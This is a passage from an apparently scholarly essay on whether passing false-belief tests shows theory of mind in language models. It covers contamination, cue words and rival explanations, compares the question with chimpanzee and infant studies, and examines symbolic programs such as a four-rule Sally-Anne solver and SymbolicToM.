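Forty passes on similar stories are not much better evidence than one, because a model that solves the first story by a trick will probably solve the other thirty-nine by the same trick. If the passes were independent, given whether the model has the ability, and each multiplied the odds by 1.125, together they would take us from even odds to about 111 to 1. They almost certainly aren't independent, so we can't multiply the ratios like this. Changing the stories so that the trick stops working is much more useful than adding more of the same kind.

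If a rival explanation makes a model without theory of mind just as likely to pass as a model with it, the ratio in the formula is 1. The pass is then not evidence either way, and it leaves our view of the model unchanged. This fits the conclusion of *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which examines arguments that explain away models' apparently mental behaviour by giving a different account of its causes. It finds these arguments powerful, but not conclusive against attributing mental states to models.

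Rival explanations also matter under the behaviour-matching standard, because a model can pass by using a trick that works only on the test stories, even if it would answer differently from people elsewhere.

### Stories the model has read before

Models have probably read the classic stories, a problem known as contamination, so Kosinski used new ones. A research assistant wrote them in August 2021, and the models learned from text collected before September of that year. The true-belief controls also help, because a model that had only memorised the usual ending would give it there too.

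Kosinski also argues that the test is not flawed just because models have read similar stories. If models acquire theory of mind at all, they do so by reading about people with false beliefs, and children seem to learn partly from stories too. This seems right, since contamination is a problem when a model passes only because it has stored the answers, or a template that the test stories happen to fit. Learning from related examples is not the same problem, and we would not discount a child's pass because of it.

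It is difficult to check which of these has happened. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* that contamination is virtually impossible to detect in closed models, whose makers do not release them or describe their training in detail. Researchers can search the training data of a few fully open models. For the rest, they can at best write stories that no model can have seen.

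Ullman's altered stories had been online since 2023, so De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote a new task for each of the principles behind them in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They compared models that reason in writing before they answer, such as GPT-5, with models that do not. The reasoning models were more robust to changes in the prompts or the stories. De Haan and colleagues think this is because these models find the correct solution more reliably, not because they reason about minds in a new way. The result is hard to explain if the models had only memorised Ullman's stories, but easier to explain if they had trained on many stories that follow the same principles.

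### Models repaired after a failure

A company can also train a model on the stories it got wrong, which Hu and colleagues call "training away" an evaluation. In their multiplication example, this is like adding an entry to the lookup table after every mistake, which raises the score without teaching the program to multiply. Ullman worried that the altered stories would be used this way, and apologised in a footnote for probably making future researchers' work harder.

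New stories are only a temporary solution, because the company may keep what testers send to its model and train on it too. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend openly available models, which stay the same from one test to the next. But these are often not the most capable models, the ones people most want to know about.

The comparison with a lookup table may also be too pessimistic. Training a neural network on a mistake changes its parameters, which also affects its answers to other questions. A model trained on enough varied mistakes about transparent bags might learn that people can see through them, as a child might after being corrected a few times. To find out, a tester could write variants of the stories on which the company had corrected the model. If the model improved on the published stories but not on the variants, it learned only the answers.

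### Hints in the wording

In a written story, unlike one acted out with dolls, the writer has already chosen what to mention. Hu and colleagues point out that readers assume the details are there for a reason. If a story mentions that Sam cannot smell what is in the bag, we suspect that the label will mislead Sam.

Single words can have the same effect. Kosinski's popcorn story introduces the label with "Yet", and a story from another set of tests describes a label as "confusingly" wrong. Hu and colleagues mainly worry that such words lead models to predict a false belief when the character knows the truth. But the same words would also help a model pass the ordinary false-belief story without tracking what the character knows.

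Kosinski's controls test this. The word "Yet" is still there when Sam looks inside the bag and when the cousin calls, but the right answer changes to "popcorn". A model that relied on the word would fail these two of the three controls. Kosinski also used "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, so that a model could not succeed by choosing the more frequent word.

Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. At first the model predicted that Sam would tell the friend about popcorn. The prediction shifted towards "chocolate" once the story mentioned the label, and became certain once the story said that Sam did not look inside. The prediction changed where it should have, but this analysis covered only one story of each type.

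A model may also pass because of a general habit that happens to produce the right answers. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people. LLaMA2 did better than people at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful or awkward without realising it. The researchers then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the remark was hurtful or awkward, and found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory. LLaMA2 may simply have tended to say that people did not know things. The speaker in a faux pas never knows, so the original test could not distinguish this habit from insight.

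### Forks in kitchens

A model can also guess from general knowledge about the world. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model might answer that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there.

The remedy is to reverse the story, so that Anne leaves the fork in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen. If we have access to the model's probabilities, we can also measure how much of its answer comes from each source. Let the score be log P(kitchen) − log P(bedroom), and suppose that it is the sum of a general preference for kitchens, b, and the effect of the story, s, which changes sign when we reverse the story:

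original score = b + s

reversed score = b − s

Here b is half the sum of the two scores, and s is half their difference. For example, a model with scores of 2.0 and 0.6 has a b of 1.3 and an s of 0.7. It answers "kitchen" both times, so it gets the reversed story wrong, even though the story does affect its answer. It would have passed a test that used only the original story. The value of s may still partly reflect a habit of naming whichever place Anne used first, so we also need the true-belief controls.

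### What a model can learn from text alone

Critics often say that models pass these tests by using the statistics of language. Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models from five families to find out how well a model can do using such statistics. The models had all learned mainly by predicting text. In one of the 12 stories used, David leaves some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out getting snacks or while he is there to see it.

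Each story had 16 versions, for 192 passages in all. The researchers varied whether the character saw the move, which place the passage mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence said where the character "thinks" the object is or "looks" for it. Every passage mentioned both places twice. A model that always chose the place mentioned first, the place mentioned last or the more frequent word would be right only half the time.

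In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time, and the average was 56.4 per cent. Of 613 people who each read one passage, 82.7 per cent answered correctly. A model with ten times as many parameters was on average about 8 percentage points more accurate. In a supplementary test, all seven larger models were sensitive to what the character had seen, but none scored above 73.4 per cent.

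Having to complete sentences was not the only reason the models did badly. When Trott and colleagues rephrased the task as a question for 21 of them, average accuracy rose only from 59.4 to 62 per cent, and the best models did not improve.

The researchers also found that the models' probabilities could not fully account for people's answers. For every model, knowing whether the character had seen the move still helped to predict those answers after the researchers had taken the model's probabilities into account. People seem to use something that these models had not learned from text.

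Both people and models were more likely to name the old location when the sentence said where the character "thinks" the object is than when it said where the character "looks" for it. This may be because we tend to say that someone thinks something when we suspect it is false. The effect was about as large in people as in the average model, so people could have learned it from language alone. The effect also makes false-belief stories a little easier and true-belief controls a little harder when testers always write "thinks".

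The study gives one reason to think a pass is more informative than the illustrative 0.8 for a model without the ability would suggest. If any model that had read enough text could pass by picking up simple word patterns, most of these models should have done well, but their average score was only a little better than guessing. Simple patterns therefore do not seem to be enough when the stories are carefully balanced. The sample did not include the strongest closed models, which Trott and colleagues expect might do better, so the scores don't show what the best models can do.

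Showing that everything a model can do comes from language statistics would not rule out that it attributes beliefs. Like the board-game network that van Dijk and colleagues describe, a model trained on text may represent more than the patterns in it. It might, for example, keep a record of who has seen what, which is known as state tracking.

### The letter to PNAS

*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in PNAS in July 2025 as a reply to Kosinski's article. Pang and colleagues think it premature to say that models have theory of mind before researchers have ruled out simpler explanations, but they are not committed to the view that models lack it. They refer to Morgan's Canon, an old rule in the study of animals that recommends explaining behaviour by simpler mental abilities where possible. They admit that the rule may lack justification,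 and that ignoring simple learned associations would also be a mistake.

Pang and colleagues suspect that companies have trained or engineered their models to solve these tasks, because scores jumped so suddenly. The jump is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kosinski counted a task as solved only if all sixteen answers were correct. If a model gets each answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves a task with probability p¹⁶, which is about 19 per cent when p is 0.90 and about 72 per cent when p is 0.98. A fairly modest improvement in individual answers could therefore account for almost all of the rise from 20 to 75 per cent. This calculation is rough, because the answers are not independent. But under the original rules, which did not include the controls, the corresponding scores rose only from 90 per cent for davinci-003 to 95 per cent for GPT-4.

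The tests that Pang and colleagues propose are more useful. A model trained on false-belief tasks may attribute a false belief to a character whenever a story has the familiar form, even if the container is transparent and the character can see what is inside. They would take that mistake as a sign of explicit training. It might also be a sign that the model does not understand transparency, which is how Kosinski had already explained similar mistakes by davinci-003.

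They also suggest trying to improve older models' scores without retraining the models. They argue that a large improvement would show that patterns in the training data can explain success on the tasks. But it could equally show that the older models already had the ability and earlier testers had not found the right way to elicit it.

Kosinski does not seem to have published an answer to the letter, but he had already addressed part of it in the original article, where he argued that superficial patterns are unlikely to let a model pass all the controls and reversed stories. He also found a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on the contents tasks and the transfer tasks, and took this to suggest that a single ability explained both. However, the eleven models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and almost any two language skills would improve together over that range.

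Pang and colleagues most want tasks with "radically different patterns" from those in the published literature, "not just novel particulars". Kosinski's tasks have new characters, containers and objects, but they are still recognisably stories about misleading labels and moved objects. A trick that works on those stories is less likely to work on a task with a different structure. Passing such a task would therefore be closer to independent evidence, and would change the odds more than passing another forty stories of the same kind.

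## Reading minds or reading behaviour in chimpanzees and young children

Researchers who study apes and toddlers had much the same argument decades earlier. Unlike a language model, a chimpanzee cannot have read the Sally-Anne story, but it may have learned what other chimpanzees tend to do from a lifetime of watching them, without ever considering what they see or believe. When apes or young children failed a test, researchers also had to work out whether the subjects lacked theory of mind or found the test too hard for other reasons.

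### Food that only one chimpanzee can see

When two chimpanzees want the same food, the dominant one usually gets it. Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, used this rivalry to find out what a subordinate chimpanzee understands about a dominant one. They made the two compete over two pieces of food, sometimes placing one where only the subordinate could see it. The dominant took almost all the food it could see and reach, but the subordinate quite often got food the dominant could not see.

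The subordinate might have noticed where the dominant was heading and gone for the other piece. To rule this out, the researchers gave the subordinate a small head start in some trials, so that it had to choose before they released the dominant. They concluded that chimpanzees know what others can see. *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, a later study by Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, found the same preference for hidden food, although it depended on the space in which the animals competed.

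There are two ways to explain the subordinate's choice:

| | Reading minds | Reading behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What it notices | A barrier stands between the dominant and one piece of food, but not the other | The same |
| What it infers about the dominant's mind | The dominant sees only the piece in the open | Nothing |
| What it knows about chimpanzees | They go for food they see | They go for food when nothing blocks their line of gaze to it |
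| What it does | Goes for the hidden piece | Goes for the hidden piece |

This is the logical problem, which Daniel Povinelli pressed in work with Jennifer Vonk and later with Derek Penn. Povinelli and Vonk (2003) point out in *Chimpanzee minds* that nobody can observe seeing directly. A chimpanzee must use something like a rival's line of gaze to conclude that the rival sees the food, so it must already be able to notice lines of gaze and connect them with what happens next. A chimpanzee that only reads behaviour needs just those abilities. The subordinate's choice is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule is 1.

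Povinelli and Vonk don't think that better controls of the same kind would help. In a follow-up study, *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001), one dominant watched an experimenter hide the food, and a different dominant sometimes took its place before the competition began. The subordinate need not have realised that the newcomer did not know where the food was. It could have used the rule that a chimpanzee will probably go for the food if it was present and facing the food when it was hidden, and probably won't if it was absent.

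Bennett had hoped that complexity would decide such cases, because an animal that reasoned only about behaviour would need more complicated inferences. The psychologist Andrew Whiten developed a similar idea. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, consider it the nearest thing to a criterion both sides might accept. Suppose six cues indicate that a rival can see something, and an animal has five ways of responding. An animal that learned each link between a cue and a response separately would need 6 × 5 = 30 rules. If it first used the cues to decide whether the rival sees the thing, and then chose a response, it would need only 6 + 5 = 11.

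Povinelli and Vonk agree that chimpanzees have intermediate states of this kind. In their example, a chimpanzee puts pursed lips and bristling hair in one category, threat display, and expects a charge to follow. But this category describes behaviour, and it replaces as many separate rules as a concept of seeing would. Simplicity is therefore a reason to posit some intermediate state, but it doesn't settle whether that state is about minds. To find out, we need a case in which an animal that understands seeing would act differently from one that only knows how others behave.

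### The goggles test

Cecilia Heyes proposed such a case in 1998. In Povinelli and Vonk's version, a chimpanzee plays with a red bucket and a blue one. When it puts the red bucket over its head, everything goes dark, but it can see through the blue one. It then sees people wearing the buckets for the first time, one person in each, and can beg from either. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it has apparently used its own experience to work out who can see.

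The test works only if the colour is arbitrary and the chimpanzee has never watched anyone else wear the buckets, because otherwise the chimpanzee might have learned how people behave in them. Povinelli's earlier experiments with ordinary buckets did not meet these conditions, so a pass would have been ambiguous. The chimpanzees failed, showing no preference for a person with a bucket on her shoulder over one with a bucket on her head.

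The first results from apes were mixed. Chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from people whose visors they had found transparent. However, in *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) also tested chimpanzees competing for food. These chimpanzees tried to steal it from behind a screen they had found opaque, rather than an identical-looking one they had seen through.

In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, combined the idea with a false-belief task. They gave each ape about five minutes' experience of one of two white cloth barriers. One was translucent from close up and the other was opaque, but they looked the same from a distance. An experimenter showed the ape food and other objects beside the barrier and then behind it. The next day, after a short reminder, the ape watched a video that was the same for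 both groups:

1. A character in the role of an ape, called Kong, hides an object in one of two boxes while a human actor watches.
2. The actor goes behind the barrier.
3. Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it.
4. The actor comes back and reaches towards the space between the boxes for six seconds.

Apes that had found the barrier opaque should expect the actor to search the first box, while apes that had seen through it should expect the actor to know that both boxes are empty. Neither group had seen anyone else use such a barrier, so they could not have learned how people behave after standing behind one.

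An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked during those six seconds. The researchers noted which box each ape looked at first, and also calculated a score from the total looking times:

score = (time on first box − time on second box) / (time on both boxes)

An ape that looked at the first box for 1.5 seconds and the other for 0.5 seconds would score 0.5, and an ape with no preference would score 0.

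Kano and colleagues tested 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, but only 30 looked at either box during the reach. The scores of the 13 in the opaque group were reliably above zero (p = 0.019), while those of the 17 in the see-through group were not (p = 0.42). The difference between the groups was also significant (p = 0.033). The groups did not differ significantly in which box the apes looked at first (p = 0.46).

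On its own, this is fairly weak evidence. The sample was small, and only one of the two measures gave the predicted result. If we halve the usual threshold of 0.05 to allow for testing two measures, the difference between the groups just misses significance. But total looking time had already proved the more consistent measure in several studies of people, and the opaque group did what apes had done in an earlier experiment without the barrier. Animals also seem able to fail the test, as dogs did in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

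Even a much larger effect would not rule out a more elaborate rule. The apes might have learned whether the barrier blocks a line of sight, and combined this with what they already knew about how people behave when their line of sight is blocked. Kano and colleagues admit this possibility, but cite a 2018 study of chimpanzees gesturing to people in mirrors as evidence against it, since a mirror lets someone see a thing without looking straight at it.

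In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that the goggles test is open to Povinelli and Vonk's own criticism, and that researchers should give animals chances to look for explanations of odd behaviour rather than ask them to predict behaviour. Povinelli has also become more pessimistic, and by 2020 thought that the earlier optimism about experiments needed "considerable dampening".

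However, the original rule, that people search for things where they last saw them, cannot explain why two groups of apes in the goggles test responded differently to the same video. A sceptic now has to say that the apes follow a rule that involves learning from their own experience what will block somebody else's view. Such a rule is much closer to understanding what others see, and the sceptic still has to explain what a full understanding would add.

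### Failures that easier tests reversed

Chimpanzees did better on tests of whether they know what others can see when they had to compete for food than when they had to beg for it, perhaps because they were more motivated. Their earlier failures in the begging experiments may have had more to do with begging from people than with not knowing what others can see.

Young children's failures have a similar history. According to *Actions do not speak louder than words*, decades of research have confirmed that children begin to pass the standard false-belief task and other, superficially different tasks at around the same age. On the traditional view, this is when they first understand that people can represent the world wrongly.

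Bloom and German doubted this partly because three-year-olds also struggle with tasks that have the same form but involve no minds. In the false-photograph task, an experimenter photographs an object and then moves it. When asked where the object is in the photograph, three-year-olds often name its new location. They may therefore struggle with the Sally task partly because they struggle with any outdated record, whether a belief or a picture.

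If the standard task is too demanding, younger children should pass a version with fewer demands. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon tested this in 2016 with children aged two and a half. In their story, someone takes the object away altogether, so the children do not have to hold back the answer about where it really is. After practising on two simple "where" questions, the children answered the test question correctly more often than chance. They failed when the researchers made the practice less useful, or kept the practice but used a story that did require holding back the true location. This suggests that the demands add up, and that a child may fail until the tester reduces several of them.

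Taking the object away makes the test easier, but it also removes the tempting wrong answer. In the Sally-Anne story, that answer lets us tell a child who ignores beliefs from one who is guessing. We therefore learn less from the easier test about what the children who fail are doing.

Other researchers tested children without asking them questions. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the best-known study, in which Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) showed 15-month-old infants an actor who had not seen a toy being moved. The infants looked longer when the actor searched the toy's new location than when the actor searched the old one. Infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect, so Onishi and Baillargeon took this to mean that the infants expected the actor to act on a false belief.

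Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that watching demands very little of infants, which may let them show abilities that the standard task hides. But they add that children could pass some of these tests by tracking only whether someone knows a fact, without understanding false beliefs. Infants, like apes, may also have learned a behaviour rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

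### Infants who looked the wrong way

A more basic worry about the infant studies is that other laboratories have often failed to replicate them. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) reported that two-year-olds looked towards where an actor with a false belief was about to search. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* notes that this evidence came from 20 children, ten in each of two conditions. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to find the effect in 48 children, and again in a preregistered study of 78.

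A difference between the two conditions may help explain what went wrong. Both end with the object removed from the scene. In the first, the actor sees the object move from the first box to the second but misses its removal, so the right prediction is the second box. In the second, the actor sees the object only in the first box, so the right prediction is the first box. Kano and colleagues report that attempts to repeat the experiment with people had more success with the first condition. A child who just looks at the last place the object was would pass that condition and fail the other, without thinking about the actor, so Kano and colleagues chose the second, harder condition for their apes.

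ManyBabies 2, a collaboration of laboratories around the world, tried to settle the matter with a much larger sample. It began by asking whether toddlers distinguish someone who knows where an object is from someone who does not, which is a simpler question than whether they understand false belief. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

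The participants watched a cartoon in which one character chases another through a forked tunnel. The fugitive hides in a box at one exit and then moves to the box at the other exit. In one version the chaser sees this, but in the other the chaser is behind a door and does not know which box to try. The chaser then enters the tunnel, and the picture freezes for four seconds while an eye tracker or webcam records which exit the participant is watching.

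As the researchers expected, adults looked towards the fugitive's exit when the chaser knew where the fugitive was, and had no preference when the chaser did not know. Toddlers looked towards the fugitive's exit in both cases. Zimmer, who worked on the project, writes in a 2025 doctoral thesis that they did so considerably more when the chaser did not know.

This result is hard to explain as a simple lack of ability. If toddlers had ignored what the chaser saw, and the two versions were otherwise equivalent, they should have looked about equally at the fugitive's exit in both. Zimmer suggests that timing may have affected them, because the chaser was away for longer in the ignorance version, or that the cartoon was too demanding. Zimmer finds such explanations plausible because other studies had found that toddlers notice what people know. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the result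 reflects the toddlers' competence or only their performance.

The large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the cartoon measured the right thing. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from ten years of ManyBabies projects that infant research has methodological limits that larger samples alone cannot overcome.

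Apperly and Butterfill have proposed an ability between following rules about behaviour and understanding beliefs. On their account, infants keep track of where a person last encountered an object. This lets them predict that the person will search in the wrong place if the object has since been moved, but not understand mistakes about what an object is. For example, someone who sees the red side of a toy, and later its blue side, may think there are two toys. Grazzani and Conte (2026) tested toddlers with an object that had two identities and found no sign that the toddlers understood false beliefs about it. This fits Apperly and Butterfill's account, but the toddlers might instead have failed because such objects are confusing.

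### When several tests agree

Each of these tests has a rival explanation, but not always the same one. In *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, Tomasello and Call (2006) object that sceptics have to invent a new behavioural rule for each experiment, usually without evidence that the animals have had the experiences needed to learn it. Suppose a chimpanzee with no understanding of seeing has a 50 per cent chance of having learned the right rule for any one test. If five tests need five unrelated rules, the chance that it has learned them all is about 3 per cent. This reasoning fails if one general rule about lines of gaze covers all five tests, which is roughly what Povinelli and Vonk believe. Tests that agree are therefore most useful when no single rival explanation explains them all.

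In a 2008 review quoted in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, Call and Tomasello gave a "definite yes" to whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense, but thought that chimpanzees probably do not understand false beliefs. Eye-tracking studies of apes have since made the second judgement less secure.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues' result with the Sally-Anne test led many researchers to think that autistic people lack theory of mind. Zimmer describes several later studies in which autistic adults did as well as others on explicit tests, despite serious difficulties in everyday social life. A 2019 review that Zimmer cites found that theory-of-mind tests did not agree well with one another and did not predict how people actually got on with others. If each test measures something different, passing or failing one of them tells us little about theory of mind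 as a whole.

Background knowledge about children and apes also helps psychologists interpret test results. Children belong to the same species as the adults who test them, and most three-year-olds who fail the standard task will pass it within a few years. Researchers mainly disagree about when theory of mind develops in children and in what form.

Chimpanzees are a harder case, but we shared an ancestor with them about six million years ago. Povinelli and Vonk warn against relying on this shared ancestry because related species can differ in important abilities, such as echolocation, which some bats have and their closest relatives lack. They suggest that humans and chimpanzees both inherited a way of predicting behaviour, and humans later evolved a second system that interprets the same behaviour in terms of mental states. If so, chimpanzees would lack theory of mind but still act much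 as we do.

Language models share no ancestor with us, but they learn from what people write, so we would expect their answers to resemble ours whatever process produces them.

We also know from other research that toddlers have limited memory and attention and find it hard to hold back an answer. This makes it reasonable to attribute a failure to the demands of the test, and it helped Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon predict which changes would help toddlers pass. A language model has different limits, which researchers have to discover separately.

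Finally, researchers running the goggles tests could control what their subjects had experienced. Kano and colleagues knew that no ape had seen anyone use the new barriers. A tester could also invent a new kind of barrier for a language model, but could seldom check what the model had read about similar ones. For an ape, seeing through a barrier is a different kind of experience from watching someone else stand behind it, and the goggles test depends on that difference. A model would have to learn about both the barrier and other people's behaviour from descriptions.

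## Symbolic programs that pass the tests

A symbolic solver is a program that answers questions by applying written rules to explicit records. A very short one passes the Sally-Anne task. Because we know exactly how it works, we can ask whether it has theory of mind without having to infer how it reached its answer, as researchers must with a chimpanzee, a toddler or a language model.

### A program with four rules

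The program notes where the marble is and who is in the room. It also has a record for each character, holding the last place where that character saw the marble, and a record for each pair of characters, holding the last place where the two of them saw it together. It follows four rules:

1. When a character enters or leaves, change the list of who is in the room.
2. When someone puts the marble in a place or finds it there, write that place in the record of every character in the room and of every pair who are both in the room.
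3. If the question is where a character will look, answer from that character's record.
4. If the question is where one character thinks another will look, answer from the record for that pair.

The table follows the records through a story that starts like the usual one and then continues.

| Event | Where the marble is | Sally's record | Anne's record | Record for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
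| Sally puts the marble in the basket | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Sally leaves | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Anne moves the marble to the box | box | basket | box | basket |
| Anne leaves | box | basket | box | basket |
| Sally comes back and finds the marble | box | box | box | basket |

If we stop after Anne moves the marble and ask where Sally will look, the program correctly answers "basket"; if we ask at the end, it correctly answers "box". If we ask at the end where Anne thinks Sally will look, it answers "basket", because Anne does not know that Sally has been back. In the true-belief control, where Sally never leaves, every record ends up as "box".

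Stories that the program gets wrong are easy to find. If Anne telephones Sally to say that she has moved the marble, the program doesn't update Sally's record, because it has no rule for telling. We could add one. But suppose Sally secretly watches through the window as Anne moves the marble. Sally now thinks Anne will look in the box, while Anne thinks Sally will look in the basket. The program has a single record for the pair, so it will get one of these beliefs wrong whatever the record contains. We could fix that too, by keeping separate records of where Sally thinks Anne will look and where Anne thinks Sally will look, but each time we, rather than the program, notice what the characters could know.

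### Does the program have theory of mind?

The test can be valid for children even though our program passes it with four rules, which nobody would credit with theory of mind. Hu and colleagues describe a robot that passes the mirror test only because an engineer programmed it to react to a red dot, and its success is no reason to stop using the mirror test with people. Similarly, our program's pass is not evidence about theory of mind, because its rules were written to pass the Sally and Anne test and it would have passed with or without theory of mind. Children don't come to the test with rules written for it, so their results can still be evidence.

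The program, though, comes closer than the robot to having the ability it is tested for. The robot's rule has nothing to do with its own body, and it would also raise its arm at a red dot on the wall. The program keeps a record for Sally that changes only when she sees the marble move, and it uses that record to answer the question about her. This works for any number of characters and moves, as long as characters learn things only by being in the room.

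A more moderate response is therefore that the program has a narrow form of the ability. It attributes to each character a belief about where one object is, and uses that belief to predict where the character will search. It does not represent desires. If the basket held a spider and Sally were terrified of spiders, we would expect her to avoid the basket, but the program would still predict that she would search there. It also cannot infer beliefs from actions. If Sally returned and walked straight to the box, we would suspect that someone had told her about the move, but the program would infer nothing. Muchovej and colleagues require a single causal model for both predicting and explaining actions, and by that standard the program does not have a theory of mind.

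Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026), would also say that our program is the wrong kind of thing to be a theory. They compare a program for one situation to a circuit diagram, which applies the theory of electromagnetism but isn't that theory. They propose that a theory of mind is more like a specialised programming language for writing such programs. Their example is memo, a language for modelling social reasoning, whose built-in terms include "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses".

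On this view, memo is a theory because it rules some programs out. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali at a bar but does not know which bar he has chosen. A careless programmer might write that Zoe picks whichever bar Ali is in. WebPPL, a more general language for reasoning about probabilities, runs this program and gives the result that they will almost certainly meet. Memo rejects the program because Zoe's choice would depend on something she does not know.

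Chandra and colleagues also describe a reduced version, memo-junior, which keeps "knows" but lacks "thinks". A memo-junior program cannot represent a friend's false belief that a sweet box full of pencils contains sweets. The closest possible program gives the friend access to the real contents and predicts that the friend will answer "pencils", as three-year-olds do. Unlike memo-junior, our four rules can represent a false belief, but only about the location of a marble.

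The rules seem to leave out nothing that matters for the Sally-Anne task. To answer the question about Sally, a person also has to remember where she last saw the marble, and her fears and habits make no difference to the answer. Theory of mind in this task therefore seems to be just record-keeping of this kind. People seem to do more than that, because they can also use Sally's belief to explain why she looks surprised and then accuses Anne, although no tester asked about either. The record-keeping may also not be specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found a mechanism in a language model that detects when beliefs, photographs and variables in computer code no longer match the current situation.

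"A narrow form of the ability" seems the best of the three responses, mainly because it sets the right expectations. Someone who hears it will expect the program to handle a third character or a fourth container, but will not rely on it to deal with spiders.

### Block's conversation machine

A program could also pass without recording what anyone saw, by looking up the right answer in a table of every story the tester might use. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an extreme version of this idea to argue against the view that being intelligent, at least in conversation, is just being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say.

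Block imagines a team of programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which everything one party says is sensible. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine will always reply sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits any clever pun it makes to the programmer who thought of it.

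Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair reply to them, but the example then shows only that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. It gives no reason to think that a real system which gives good answers is likely to lack intelligence, since real systems have to fit inside real computers.

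Block also does not require intelligent beings to work the way people do. If Martians behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms, he thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that they were intelligent. He rules out only certain processes, such as looking up replies that someone else has composed. His position therefore lies between behaviour-matching and computation-matching.

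A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Block had already considered one possible behavioural sign, that the machine could not discuss this week's news, and answered that an intelligent castaway could not discuss it either.

Our four-rule program is not much like Block's machine. If any of 20 events can happen at each step of a story, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, stories of ten events. A lookup table needs an entry for each, while the four rules cover them all without anyone working out the answers in advance. But we gave the program the important insight in the Sally-Anne task, which is that people who are out of the room do not see what happens in it.

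Block allows that a machine built by people could have intelligence of its own, just as our intelligence is our own although our parents helped to produce it. He expects such a machine to have general mechanisms for learning and solving problems. Our program has none, but a language model does learn, so it is harder to dismiss its apparent intelligence as that of its makers.

### Language models with a solver attached

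A symbolic solver needs its events in a fixed form, so a person or another program must first recognise that "Sally popped out for some air" means that Sally left the room. Since 2023, researchers have used language models for this step.

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system called SymbolicToM. It goes through a story sentence by sentence and maintains a graph, or network of linked facts, for what each character believes. It also maintains graphs for nested beliefs, such as what Bob thinks Alice believes. After each event, it updates only the graphs whose characters all witnessed the event. To find out where Bob thinks Alice will look for the celery, it selects the Bob–Alice graph, collects the sentences it used to build that graph, and asks a language model "Where is the celery?", which the model can answer without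 tracking anyone's beliefs.

The test was ToMi, a set of Sally-Anne stories built from six types of sentence. SymbolicToM raised GPT-3's accuracy by 38 percentage points, to 92 per cent. On three sets of stories with altered structures, GPT-4 scored 58, 62 and 97 per cent alone, and 100 per cent on all three with SymbolicToM. A version of GPT-3 that Sclar and colleagues had trained on ToMi scored 98.5 per cent on the original stories but at most 68 per cent on the altered sets.

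The system counts everyone in a place as a witness to whatever happens there. Sclar and colleagues point out that this fails for large places, since someone in the USA does not see everything that happens there. Even ToMi's official answers can be too simple. In one story, Ethan goes from the front yard to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object out of the basket. The official answer is that Ethan thinks it is still in the basket. In a small survey, 80 per cent of people agreed when the object was a hat and Oliver moved it to a box. Only 20 per cent agreed when he moved an apple to a pantry, probably because pantries tend to be near kitchens, where Ethan now was. A solver that follows the rules would be marked correct on the apple version, even though most people surveyed disagreed with its answer.

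### PDDL-MIND

In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a solver to find out what harder tests measure. Their system, PDDL-MIND, is named after the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which a programmer describes each action by its effects and its preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen.

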